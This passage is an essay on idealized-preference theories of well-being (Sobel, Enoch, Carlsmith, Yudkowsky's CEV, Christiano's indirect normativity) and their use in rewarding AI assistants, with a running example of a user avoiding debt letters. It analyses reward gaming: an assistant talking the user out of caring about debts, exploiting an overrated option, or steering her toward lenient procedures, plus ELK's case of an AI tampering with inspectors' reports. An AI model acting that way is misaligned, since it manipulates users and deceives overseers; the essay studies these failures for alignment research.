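Sobel anticipated the reply that these are limits of human minds, which an ideal judge need not have. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, he argues that the limits "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. An Ana without them might find the real Ana's concerns trivial. Sobel even suggests that she might think the real Ana's life so diminished that death would be better. Railton's second layer helps a little, since the advisor is supposed to take the real Ana's limits into account, but the advisor still decides with a mind that lacks them.

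A better reply is to require less information, which Murphy suggests might let a theory escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. The theory also doesn't have to rank every life against every other, since some pairs of lives may have no exact ranking, just as there is no exact point at which a man becomes bald. This reply suits the designers of Ana's assistant well, because they only need a judge who can compare the four things the assistant might do this week, and that judge doesn't need to have experienced a thousand first kisses. But someone now has to decide which information Ana needs, a decision that "full information" had seemed to make unnecessary.

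### Do the facts settle what she wants?

Velleman's objection to Brandt would apply even if Ana could take in everything. People take in facts as figures, sentences or pictures, and the same fact can move Ana differently in different forms. Suppose a repayment plan would cost her $310 a month for three years, or $11,160 in all. The monthly figure might make her want to start, and the total might make her want to put the letters back in the drawer. Brandt asks for the most vivid presentation, but each figure can be vivid in a different way. So what Ana would want after seeing all the facts may depend on how they were presented.

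We might require that the informed Ana see every accurate presentation. That helps with the monthly figure and the total, which she can easily consider together, but it helps less with long stories and vivid images, because their order matters and the last one may stay with her. We might instead count only the desires she would have under every accurate presentation. Her wish to know what she owes would probably count. Her choice between clearing the debts in three lean years and in six easier ones might not, and then the theory would not settle that choice. This is a problem for a reward, because training requires a number for every reply.

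Presentation is also the main thing a conversational assistant controls. If its reward depended on Ana's verdict after it had informed her, it could influence that verdict by choosing which figure to give her, even if everything it said was true.

Information can also change desires in ways that have nothing to do with reasons. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* asks what would follow if learning all the facts about snails happened to make people want to count blades of grass. Full information would have caused the new desire, but it is hard to believe that counting grass would therefore be good for them. The post's author would let the advisor change a person's ultimate ends only for reasons. Railton, according to the author, thinks that information could change them. A commenter defends the more permissive view, arguing that we could accept the strange result and add that human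 psychology is very unlikely to work that way. A fully informed person would also know where her new desire came from and might want to be rid of it.

Both positions create problems for the designers. If they hold Ana's ultimate ends fixed, the informed Ana does little more than correct her mistakes about means, and the designers still need to know what her ultimate ends are. If they let information change her ends, they have to distinguish the changes that come from her understanding something new from those that the information merely causes.

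### Why improve anyone's desires at all?

David Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), questions the authority of the informed judge. It makes sense to improve a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, any reading would be right and we would have no reason to improve the watch. Similarly, it makes sense to correct Ana's desires if they are instruments for detecting what is good for her anyway. But subjectivists think her desires make things good for her, so they can't give this reason for correcting them.

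Enoch thinks this leaves subjectivists with a dilemma. They have a natural reason to rely on people's actual desires, which give hopeless answers in cases such as the doomed marriage, but no reason of their own to prefer idealized desires, which give much better answers. Getting the right answers isn't reason enough, Enoch says, because many different theories could be made to fit them. He also thinks subjectivists can't appeal to the fact that people usually imagine an option more fully before they trust their desire for it, because people do this on the assumption, perhaps wrong, that value exists independently of what they want. He concedes that subjectivists are in a better position if they mean to revise our ordinary idea of value instead of describing it, and Sobel notes that many of them have meant to do that.

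Sobel replies that subjectivists do have an obvious reason, which is that information gives a person an accurate idea of what she is choosing. He describes a careful ice cream test in which tasters cleanse their palates, arrive equally hungry and try the flavors in varying order. The organizers can design the test without any view about which flavor a taster ought to like. They are trying to make sure she knows what each flavor tastes like, and she then chooses by her own preference. In the same way, the informed Ana needs an accurate forecast of what it would be like to live with each option.

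According to Sobel, a desire based on a false picture is a desire for the option as the person imagines it, not as it is. If Ana wants to ignore the letters because she imagines the debts will expire, she wants a future she can't have. On his view, preferring her informed desires just means taking what she wants seriously.

Enoch also claims that only actual desires connect a person to her good without alienating her from it. Sobel finds this implausible, because people ask locals which restaurants are good and don't treat the preferences they would form on hearing the answer as a threat to who they are. Zhuang recently raised a harder case, in which David is miserable in a foreign city and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. A fully informed David might love music and want the real David to go. But if the real David has no feeling for music, Zhuang doubts that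 the informed David's wish gives him any reason to go. Sobel answers a similar worry by saying that if someone would like butter pecan ice cream on trying it, then it suits him even if he doesn't want it now. That answer works if the real David would enjoy the festival once he got there, but Zhuang's objection is more convincing if only a transformed David would enjoy it.

Sobel acknowledges that his defense works only to the extent that the idealization produces an accurate forecast, and he argued in an earlier paper that nobody could have such a forecast for every possible life. He still considers informed-desire accounts the most plausible available. The defense is more convincing for a few nearby options, where a forecast is at least conceivable, than for a complete ranking of lives.

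The dispute matters to a designer because it affects the informed judge's role. If Ana's good exists independently of her desires, as in Enoch's watch comparison, then the informed Ana's verdict is evidence about the target. She can be wrong, and an AI can gain by finding out where. If Sobel is right, her verdict *is* the target and can't be wrong, so getting the target right depends entirely on specifying the right informed Ana. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, thinks both critics and defenders have overlooked how different the roles of idealization can be in a subjectivist theory.

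### When several idealizations disagree

The theories differ in how much they would improve a person. As Sobel describes them, Bernard Williams only removed false beliefs, while David Lewis asked for a completely accurate imagination but not for every true belief. Railton asked for complete knowledge. These differences matter mainly if they lead to different verdicts, and Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that they may well do so.

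He begins with an imaginary robot whose goal, making paperclips, is written in a particular slot in its program. We could make the robot as knowledgeable as we liked and check the slot to confirm that its values hadn't changed. But we wouldn't need to idealize the robot to learn its values, because we could read them in the slot. People have no such slot. Their desires, habits and judgments often conflict, and the idealization is supposed to turn them into a consistent set of values. On this view, a person's values are whatever the idealization produces, so we can't test it by whether it preserves them.

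In one of Carlsmith's cases, an altruist learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to him. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Should his idealized self have read it? He may well consider it brainwashing before he reads it, but afterward he would say that it had opened his eyes. In another case, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate machines for a purpose no human could understand. The ordinary Carlsmith could make a world of happy puppies instead. The giant insists that this would be a terrible mistake, and Carlsmith asks whether there is any fact about which of them is right.

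Something would have to select the correct procedure, and Carlsmith considers three candidates. The first is the facts. But if we can't work out what to want for its own sake from some of the facts, it is unclear why we could from all of them. The facts also don't determine how much weight to give a general principle against a strong intuition about a particular case.

Another candidate is the person's present view of how to reflect. Rosati defends a theory of this kind, based on the desires we would have under conditions that we ourselves find authoritative, at least when sober and aware. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for what an AI should aim at, also relies partly on who people wish they were. This approach is appealing because it leaves Ana in charge. But she may be torn about how to reflect, just as she is torn about the debts. Carlsmith also asks why her views about how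 to reflect should outrank her other desires, and how she could find out that her preferred method was mistaken.

That leaves her idealized view of how to idealize, which is circular. Requiring that the person who comes out of a procedure approve of it would be much too easy a test to pass. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing, because it led to more paperclips.

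Carlsmith takes seriously the best reply, that most reasonable procedures may converge, and that even if they don't, they may still agree on a great deal. None of his plausible idealized selves, for example, wants to spend its life eating bricks. This probably settles quite a lot for Ana, since it is hard to think of a sensible way of informing her that would lead her to approve of an assistant that hid her letters. The procedures seem less likely to agree where her ends conflict, such as on how much money her peace of mind is worth.

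Carlsmith concludes that a person has to choose which idealized self to follow, and can't just discover which one has authority over her. She can consult many of them as advisors, but in choosing among them she partly creates her own values. A training program, however, has to turn the chosen advisor's verdict into a score, and someone other than Ana will usually have chosen that advisor.

### Who picks the procedure for Ana

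Rewarding the assistant for an informed verdict prevents one kind of gaming, in principle. A fully informed Ana knows that her creditors won't give up, so telling the real Ana that they will no longer increases the reward unless the claim also misleads the estimator. The assistant could still increase its reward by changing Ana's ultimate desires, because every idealization starts from the desires she has. These include desires the assistant has encouraged, as well as those she has lowered to fit her circumstances, which philosophers call adaptive preferences.

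The choice of procedure offers another way to get a high score. Suppose one team informs Ana by having her study her accounts and what each option would do to them, and she gives the same ratings as before. A second team takes Sobel's accurate forecast literally and has her experience each possible year from the inside. In the year when the assistant talked her out of minding the debts, she feels contented. Suppose she then adopts the contented person's rating, which was 9. Both teams can say they gave her accurate information, but the second team's procedure lets the assistant's persuasion affect her rating again, because that information includes what life is like once she has been persuaded.

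A third team gives most weight to Ana's wish to be someone who manages her own affairs, and its version of Ana dislikes help of any kind. All the ratings are again invented.

| What the assistant does | Ana who studies the accounts | Ana who experiences each year | Lower of these two | Ana who wants to manage alone | Lowest of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Solve | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
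| Soothe | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Persuade | 2 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first procedure favors solving the person's problem, while the second favors persuading the person. Persuasion is far less work because it takes a few evenings of conversation and doesn't require dealing with creditors. A developer who adopted the second procedure would get a higher score for an easier job, and could defend the choice with a respectable argument about well-being.

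This need not involve bad faith. Sobel argues that anyone who wanted to rig a theory of well-being would be unlikely to choose full information, since nobody knows what a fully informed person would want. That is a fair defense of philosophers, but designers have to build an estimator, which produces a number for every procedure they try. If they try several and keep the one under which training goes most smoothly, they may select a lenient procedure without intending to. Wang and colleagues' more lenient simulator is tempting for a similar reason. If the assistant itself can affect which procedure applies to Ana, the process is also riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, and the assistant has an incentive to steer her toward a lenient one.

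Combining the procedures helps to some extent. With a weight of w on the Ana who experiences each year and 1 − w on the Ana who studies the accounts, persuading beats solving when

9w + 2(1 − w) > 7w + 8(1 − w),

that is, when w is greater than 3/4. An even split would therefore still favor solving. A more cautious rule rewards each option by the lower of the two ratings, which makes use of the partial agreement that Carlsmith describes. Solving then gets 7 and persuading only 2, so the assistant gains nothing by pleasing just one version of Ana.

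The results of both rules depend on which versions of Ana are on the list. If the designers add the Ana who wants to manage alone and keep the cautious rule, the score for solving falls to 3, and the assistant would earn its highest reward, 4, by doing nothing about her debts. If Carlsmith is right, there may be no fact about Ana that settles whether that third version belongs on the list.

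## Predicting what a person would endorse

Suppose the designers base the reward on what Ana would endorse if she studied her accounts, starting with the desires she had on Monday, before the assistant mentioned the debts. This version of Ana is hypothetical, so the designers can't ask her what she would conclude, and a program has to predict it.

Nothing the assistant does later can change her verdict, whatever authority philosophers grant it. But the reward depends on how well the program predicts that verdict.

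### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the best-known goal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The paper is about a superintelligent AI and all of humanity, but it begins with an example about one man, Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B.

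Yudkowsky gives several reasons why handing over box A wouldn't help Fred. Fred would be happier opening box B, and he would later wish he had chosen it. He wanted the box with the diamond, and he would have asked for box B if he had known the diamond was there. These reasons all favor box B for Fred, but the same considerations conflict in Ana's case. If the assistant persuades her not to mind the debts, she is happier next week than if it had helped her with them, and more satisfied looking back after a year. The only consideration against persuading her is that she wouldn't choose it if she knew the facts.

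Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this last sense his *volition*, and the procedure for working it out the *dynamic*. He warns that calling a procedure by this name doesn't make it work, since someone could give the name to a program that simulates replacing Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves.

The full proposal changes people in four ways and asks what they would then want:

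- They know more. Fred learns where the diamond is.
- They think faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler method after another week's thought.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. In another example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. His mind shows that he simply hates Steve, although he believes hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so the dynamic leaves it out.
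- They have grown up further together. The dynamic models people who influence one another, and not people who decide alone in a padded cell.

The AI then acts where the results converge and where people's wishes support each other. It considers how strong a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. People's extrapolated wishes also determine which of their desires the dynamic should consider and whether something else should replace it.

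Ana's designers need only the part about one person, for which Yudkowsky offers three measures of how far to trust a prediction. *Spread* is how unpredictable the volition is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when Ana resents both being offered help and not being offered it. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now, ranging from one she would readily agree with to one she would find incomprehensible.

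Yudkowsky wanted all three to weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that". If our distant future selves had an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that might justify protecting the cheesecake we have, but not filling our lives with it. A similar rule would help Ana, because a forecast that she would regret being talked out of her worries could stop the assistant, while a forecast that she would come to be grateful for it would do little to justify going ahead. Later in the same essay, however, he made his rules about influence optional additions, because they might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace.

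If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, his AI is supposed to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. A reward has no natural equivalent to this, because training has to score every reply.

The dynamic also needs far more evidence than a chatbot has. Yudkowsky imagines that the AI might have a complete readout of Fred's brain, or at least an approximate model of his mind. He considered an ordinary, hand-written program for extrapolating volition utterly hopeless, so the AI itself has to make the predictions. (Byrnes doubts that anyone could install a goal like this in the first place.)

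Yudkowsky argued that people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because we predict badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept that. Yudkowsky thought AIs would need different precautions. But an assistant that knows Ana only from a chat window knows less about her than most of her friends do, so the rule for friends seems safer for it.

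### Defining the verdict exactly

Yudkowsky described his dynamic as "something complicated". Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to define such a dynamic mathematically in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would work out what the goal should be.

His construction begins with a mathematical model of one person's brain, based on brain-imaging data. It then places the modeled person in an idealized environment with an unlimited computer and as much time as she wants. She can reflect for centuries, make herself comfortable and create other people to work with. Her final output defines the quantity the AI tries to maximize.

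Nobody has to run the process that defines what a person would endorse. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to letting *n* be the number of primes below 2 to the power 2^100, which defines *n* exactly, although calculating it is much harder. The AI only has to reason about what the person would produce, and some of that looks easy. We can be fairly sure that she wouldn't ask for people to be tortured, and an AI that understood people as well as we do could be too.

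Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences.

The construction protects its target well. If the modeled person receives no messages from the AI, the AI can't flatter her or wear her down, and her verdict is a fixed mathematical fact. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, learning about it can be uninfluenceable. But an exact definition doesn't make the verdict predictable. Suppose the designers supplied only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code that identifies the data but can't feasibly be used to recover it. The definition would still pick out the same person and verdict, but the AI could learn nothing about her from it. A weak AI with the raw scans might not be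 much better off. It could instead learn about people by watching or questioning them, but that kind of evidence can mislead it.

The person whose verdict it predicts is also in a very strange position. If Ana woke up alone with an infinitely powerful computer, she could infer that she was hypothetical. She might become bored or resentful, or spend the first century on pleasures and come out with different values. Small choices at the start could affect everything that followed. It's hard to say how anyone would check a prediction about her.

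### Deferring to protected people in the future

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, includes a later version that is much closer to ordinary life. In it, the people who reflect might really exist in the future. The AI protects them while they live as usual, eating normal food and breathing normal air, and its task is to predict what they would want.

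A person may be unable to tell whether a future several years away is going well. She can more easily tell whether someone slightly further in the future is still in a good position to judge. For example, a person in 2028 considers whether the person in 2029 deserves her trust, and the person in 2029 does the same for the person in 2030. The AI looks for actions that people at the far end of this chain would approve of. For each link, it only has to answer fairly plain questions about what is happening to someone, which is easier than judging whether the distant future is good.

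Short links make each judgment easier, but small changes can add up. Suppose each Ana in the chain trusts a successor who rates persuasion no more than 0.2 points higher than she does. Monday's informed Ana rates it 2, so after 35 links the rating can reach 9 without any Ana objecting. The protections are meant to keep manipulation out of the chain, but a chatbot that talks to Ana most evenings is part of her ordinary life, so the designers would have to exclude its influence explicitly.

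The plain questions also need honest answers, and most of *Eliciting latent knowledge* is about how to get them. It describes a *predictor*, which forecasts what will happen, and a *reporter*, which is trained to answer people's questions using the predictor's knowledge. The reporter might learn to translate that knowledge directly, or it might learn to simulate a human and give the answer a person would reach from the same observations. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers until something tampers with the evidence, so training on questions that people can check may not separate them. The evidence includes reports from human inspectors, and in the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the AI incapacitates the inspectors and writes their report itself.

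Ana's estimator could fail in the same way even though she isn't incapacitated. Its prediction of whether an informed Ana would endorse last night's conversation might be the answer a sympathetic reader of the transcript would give. The transcript ends with Ana saying she has made her peace with the debts.

Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters in different ways if they were handed a powerful AI with little time to prepare, and they would distrust any action that even one reporter flagged. A reporter that detects something a human would have missed deserves attention even when it is in the minority. This approach fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or simply for being different. They thought it might work in straightforward cases but were pessimistic about models that have learned to plan and optimize internally.

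### Written standards and model judges

In a simpler design, developers write down what good behavior is, and a language model judges replies by that text. This requires no brain scan or chain of future people. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach "values-as-text". Its examples include constitutional AI (Anthropic's method of training models on written principles) and the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave).

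In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic says that relying on Claude can be fine, for example for code that a user couldn't write alone, but that it matters a great deal whether the user would endorse that reliance on reflection. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to flatter people or to aim at engagement or reliance for their own sake, and it wants Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. When someone leans on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while helping the person find support elsewhere.

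OpenAI took a more behavioral approach in October 2025, when it added a section on respecting users' real-world ties to its Model Spec. The section tells the assistant to support users' connections with other people and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. A judge can check a transcript for this behavior more easily than it can check what a user would endorse, though a reply could pass and Ana's letters could still go unopened.

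These texts are used in training as well as to guide the finished model. Anthropic says that it uses the constitution at several stages of training, and that Claude uses it to generate training data, including rankings of possible replies. When a ranking depends on what a user would endorse, a model is predicting what the user would conclude after reflection that never took place. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't say how much the part of the constitution about users' endorsement affects the rankings. In 2024, OpenAI described a related method, deliberative alignment, in which a model that can read the relevant safety rules scores the answers of the model in training.

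Edelman and colleagues object that text of this sort doesn't specify what a value is or how values fit together, and leaves the language model to interpret it. If the judge is told only to reward what Ana would endorse on reflection, it has to choose the procedure for that reflection. It may imagine Ana studying her accounts in one conversation and experiencing each possible year in the next. Edelman and colleagues want more structured models of value, which could distinguish a change of mind that a person would endorse from one produced by pressure or manipulation. They say this work is still mostly theoretical.

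Approval given during a conversation is a poor guide for the judge. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, point out that people say they want accurate and honest AI but reward replies that agree with them. Kazeev and Phan would rather not rely on predicted preferences to address this. Asking people what they would want if one of their beliefs turned out to be false is better, they think, but still makes accuracy depend on preference. They propose making competence the objective, with accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints, and defend this as what people want from an AI on reflection.

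Competence here is judged by results. A business plan should succeed, and the grader should decide in advance how to measure success. For Ana, the measure might be how much she owes after six months. But Kazeev and Phan warn that grading a system on results rewards beneficial lies. For example, patients are more likely to stick to a treatment if the system exaggerates its confidence in it. Kazeev and Phan therefore make honesty a constraint that good results can't outweigh.

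Predicted endorsement can also reward a lie. If the assistant falsely told Ana that a creditor was about to sue, she might open the letters that night, and an informed Ana might well be glad the assistant had lied. A designer who still objects to the lie needs a separate rule against such lies.

### The same behavior, different preferences

Even with a record of everything Ana does, the judge couldn't infer what she wants without further assumptions, because her behavior alone doesn't show which of her choices are mistakes.

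Say that opening a letter costs Ana 3 units of dread today and saves her *s* units in later fees. She opens it only if

−3 + 0.2*s* > 0,

that is, if it would save her more than 15. Perhaps she cares about the fees in full, but gives the future only a fifth of its proper weight when the envelope is in her hand. Call this the impatient Ana. Or perhaps she cares about fees only a fifth as much, and makes no mistake at all. Call this the unbothered Ana. The two behave identically for every value of *s*. When a letter would save 10, both leave it in the drawer. By her own standards, though, the impatient Ana loses −3 + 10 = 7 by doing so, while the unbothered Ana avoids a loss of 1. An assistant ought to help one of them open the letter and leave the other alone.

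Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behavior, mistakes included. The person's behavior is the policy π = *p*(*R*). Many pairs produce the same π:

| What Ana supposedly wants | How she supposedly chooses |
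|---|---|
| Exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| The opposite of what she does | As badly as possible |
| Nothing at all | By habit, whatever she wants |

All three fit everything Ana has done and would do in any other situation, so no amount of data on her behavior can rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't help either. Once we have a program that reproduces Ana's behavior, we need only a few more lines to add that she wants whatever she does, or that she wants the opposite. These absurd accounts are therefore almost as simple as any account can be. A sensible account also has to include which of her actions are mistakes, and her behavior doesn't contain that information, so it is probably more complicated.

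We could ask Ana on Sunday whether she plans to open Monday's letter. The dread and the savings are both in the future then, so the impatient Ana gives them equal weight and says yes, while the unbothered Ana says no. The answer distinguishes them only if it shows what she really wants and not, say, how responsible she likes to appear. Armstrong calls this kind of premise a normative assumption. It may be reasonable, but somebody has to supply it. In *Normative assumptions*, a blog post, he discusses assuming that people's stated regrets are accurate, and then extending this to what they say in general, though he adds that people sometimes lie or mislead.

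People understand one another, presumably because they share many assumptions of this kind. A language model trained on human writing has probably absorbed many of them, so the theorem is less worrying for a model judge than for a system that starts from behavior alone. But the model also absorbs conflicting assumptions, because people write admiringly both about facing up to a problem and about learning to accept it. A judge that leans toward acceptance could classify the persuaded Ana as having gained perspective.

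### How well relatives predict patients' choices

Medicine offers a human benchmark. When a patient can't make decisions, doctors in many places ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler (2006) reviewed 16 studies that tested such predictions. Patients who could still speak for themselves said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

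These people had often known the patient for decades, and most of the questions were about accepting or refusing a particular treatment. Nobody was trying to mislead them, so their errors came from ordinary ignorance and misjudgment. Ana's estimator has a harder task because an informed Ana has never given an answer that researchers could compare with its predictions, as they could with the patients' answers.

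William Smucker and colleagues (2000) found that guessing the most common preference predicted older patients' choices about life-sustaining treatment as well as their chosen surrogates did. Annette Rid and Wendler have proposed a "patient preference predictor" that would use a patient's characteristics to estimate what they would choose. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) suggest training a language model on the patient's own writings and records, but they did not test how accurate it would be.

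A personalized model should be better at recognizing what is unusual about a patient. But much of Ana's available writing would be her conversations with the assistant, the part of the record that the assistant can influence. The designers could leave out everything she wrote after the assistant first mentioned the debts. The model would then have less information about her, but the assistant couldn't improve its score by changing how she talks.

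### One overrated option

A predictor that is usually right can still be a bad reward. Suppose Ana's estimator makes a single mistake, treating her contentment after being persuaded as the judgment she would make if she were informed.

| What the assistant does | Informed, uninfluenced Ana's rating | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Solve | 8 | 8 |
| Soothe | 3 | 3 |
| Persuade | 2 | 9 |

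The estimator is exactly right about three options, including soothing, which the current-state reward favored. But training now favors persuading, by 9 to 8. Ana ends up with an outcome she would rate 2 on reflection, which is slightly worse than soothing and much worse than the 8 she could have had.

Ordinary testing could easily miss this error. Suppose that before training, the assistant tries persuasion in one conversation out of 100, and the estimator is off by 7 points in that conversation and accurate in the rest. Its average error is then only 0.07 points. If training then makes persuasion the usual reply, the error is 7 points in nearly every conversation. Surrogates face this problem less. A daughter may misjudge what her father would want for a few treatments, but no process searches for the treatment she overestimates most.

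The search can be quite short. If each of 20 bad replies has an independent 10% chance of being badly overrated, the chance that at least one of them is overrated is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88.

Real errors aren't independent, and training doesn't sample replies this way, but a large training run tries far more than 20 replies. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on hackable rewards makes it unlikely that any realistic estimator is free of errors that training can exploit.

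Several judges are better than one if their mistakes differ, because the designers can again base each option's reward on its lowest rating. Christiano and colleagues would use their reporters in a similar way. The method fails if all the judges were trained on similar text and rate resignation as wisdom.

Designers could look for the mistake directly if they had the correct ratings for many more examples of persuasion to give the estimator, but they don't have those ratings. Researchers could measure the surrogates' accuracy because they could ask the patients. To measure this estimator's accuracy, someone would have to give real people the facts and time to think about them, and then find out what they endorse.

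## Asking people to reflect, with the AI taking part

Designers could also ask Ana herself to reflect and base the assistant's reward on her conclusion, so that no program has to predict it. But reflection takes time and most people need help with it, and an AI costs less than any other helper.

Without help, people's answers tend to be short and vague. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed 1,500 written statements about how an AI should behave, which they call "top of mind" preferences. The statements averaged 40 words. Nearly half of the respondents asked for truthfulness, but some meant sourced claims, some meant expert opinion and some wanted to hear unpopular views. If the reward were based on such answers, the estimator would have to guess what each person meant.

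### From a guided dialogue to a reward

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that helps a person work out what they value and then uses the conversation as a reward function. In their main study, 21 people watched a simulated farm in which an agent picks apples near three other agents, each with its own orchard. Each participant had to work out what it would mean for that agent to behave respectfully. The dialogue has four steps:

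1. The system sorts recordings of the agent's behavior into clusters and shows the participant a typical one from each. The participant says whether it is respectful, and why.
2. A language model reads these comments, guesses which features the participant is relying on, and suggests others to consider.
3. The participant responds to the guesses and suggestions. If their view has changed, they go back and judge the recordings again.
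4. Once they call their view stable, the system asks about the recording it is least sure of.

To find that recording, the system calculates

U = 1 − |p − q|,

where p and q are the probabilities that the model gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.95 and 0.05 give only 0.1. The finished reward function is a language model with the whole conversation in its prompt. It gives new behavior a 1 if it considers "respectful" the likelier label and a 0 otherwise.

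Participants then labeled 50 scenarios themselves. The reward models matched their labels 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. These figures give both labels equal weight, so guessing would score 50%. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and the figures were 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. With so few people, the true gain from the dialogue could plausibly be from 4 to 27 points.

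The dialogue works best where people disagree and have little time. On the farm, a small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's own labels reached only 59%, while the dialogue used just four examples. In the car study, where participants agreed more, the same kind of network reached 79%, much better than the dialogue. Even 68% is low for a reward. Blair and colleagues tested the reward on fixed scenarios and did not train an agent to score well on it, so we don't know how many of its errors an agent would find.

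In interviews, Blair and colleagues learned that the system's suggestions had changed how some participants defined respect. They think this shows that reflection worked as intended, and it may have. Someone who had only thought about whose orchard the agent was in might be glad to be reminded that it could also pick up garbage. But participants labeled the test scenarios after the dialogue, so a reward model that had read the dialogue could agree with them more often because it understood them better or because they had moved toward the system's suggestions, and the accuracy figures can't separate these explanations.

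A study of social media feeds gives a slightly better test, because people judged the feeds that an interview produced. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked 400 people to describe the feed they wanted. Some then had an interview with a language model, which raised points they might have overlooked, such as how much sarcasm they would accept in a humorous feed. The rest got similar instructions in writing. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one built from their first description, and 29% preferred the original. Without the interview, preferences split almost evenly. The interviewer suggested directions and examples, so it too may have influenced what people wanted. But people rated real posts, so it is less likely that they preferred the new feed merely because they had enjoyed the conversation.

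### Recommending what people would ideally want

Larger experiments have used a simpler substitute for reflection, asking people what they would ideally want. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023), 898 people rated how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers trained models to predict both ratings from a reader's reactions to other articles. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants, choosing it by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference, or at random.

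The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the first two methods would have picked different articles. For example, the ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal. Participants could accept the recommendation or choose a random article instead, but everyone read the recommended one either way.

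| Outcome (ratings from 1 to 7) | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed the article | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

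A current-state reward based on enjoyment would have favored the scandal, while one based on whether people thought they were better off would have favored the finance tips. So the choice of anchor can reverse the result with real people as well as with Ana. The differences are modest, though, and participants gave their ratings just after reading a single article. Some may have said the finance tips made them better off because they expect finance tips to be useful.

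The recommender in this experiment also could not have influenced the ideals it was trained on, because its models learned them from people who had never received its recommendations. A commercial system that kept retraining on its own users might learn from ideals it had already changed.

What people click on can differ considerably from what they say they value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X. Users' stated values correlated positively (0.30) with the values expressed by the accounts they followed, but negatively (−0.15) with the values the ranking algorithm amplified. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the reason, since people often reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm counts those replies as interest.

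Stated preferences have side effects of their own. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for 806 users and the latest tweets from accounts those users followed, then asked the users which tweets they wanted to see more of. In the version published in 2025, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but its political choices lower (by 0.18).

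Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed from the ten tweets that each user rated highest, out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common in both feeds. The simulation may exaggerate the effect because it had so few tweets to choose from, and a real platform could find more civil posts by opponents. Still, people can sincerely ask for less of what makes them uncomfortable. If someone asked Ana how her assistant should ideally behave, she might say it should stop mentioning money.

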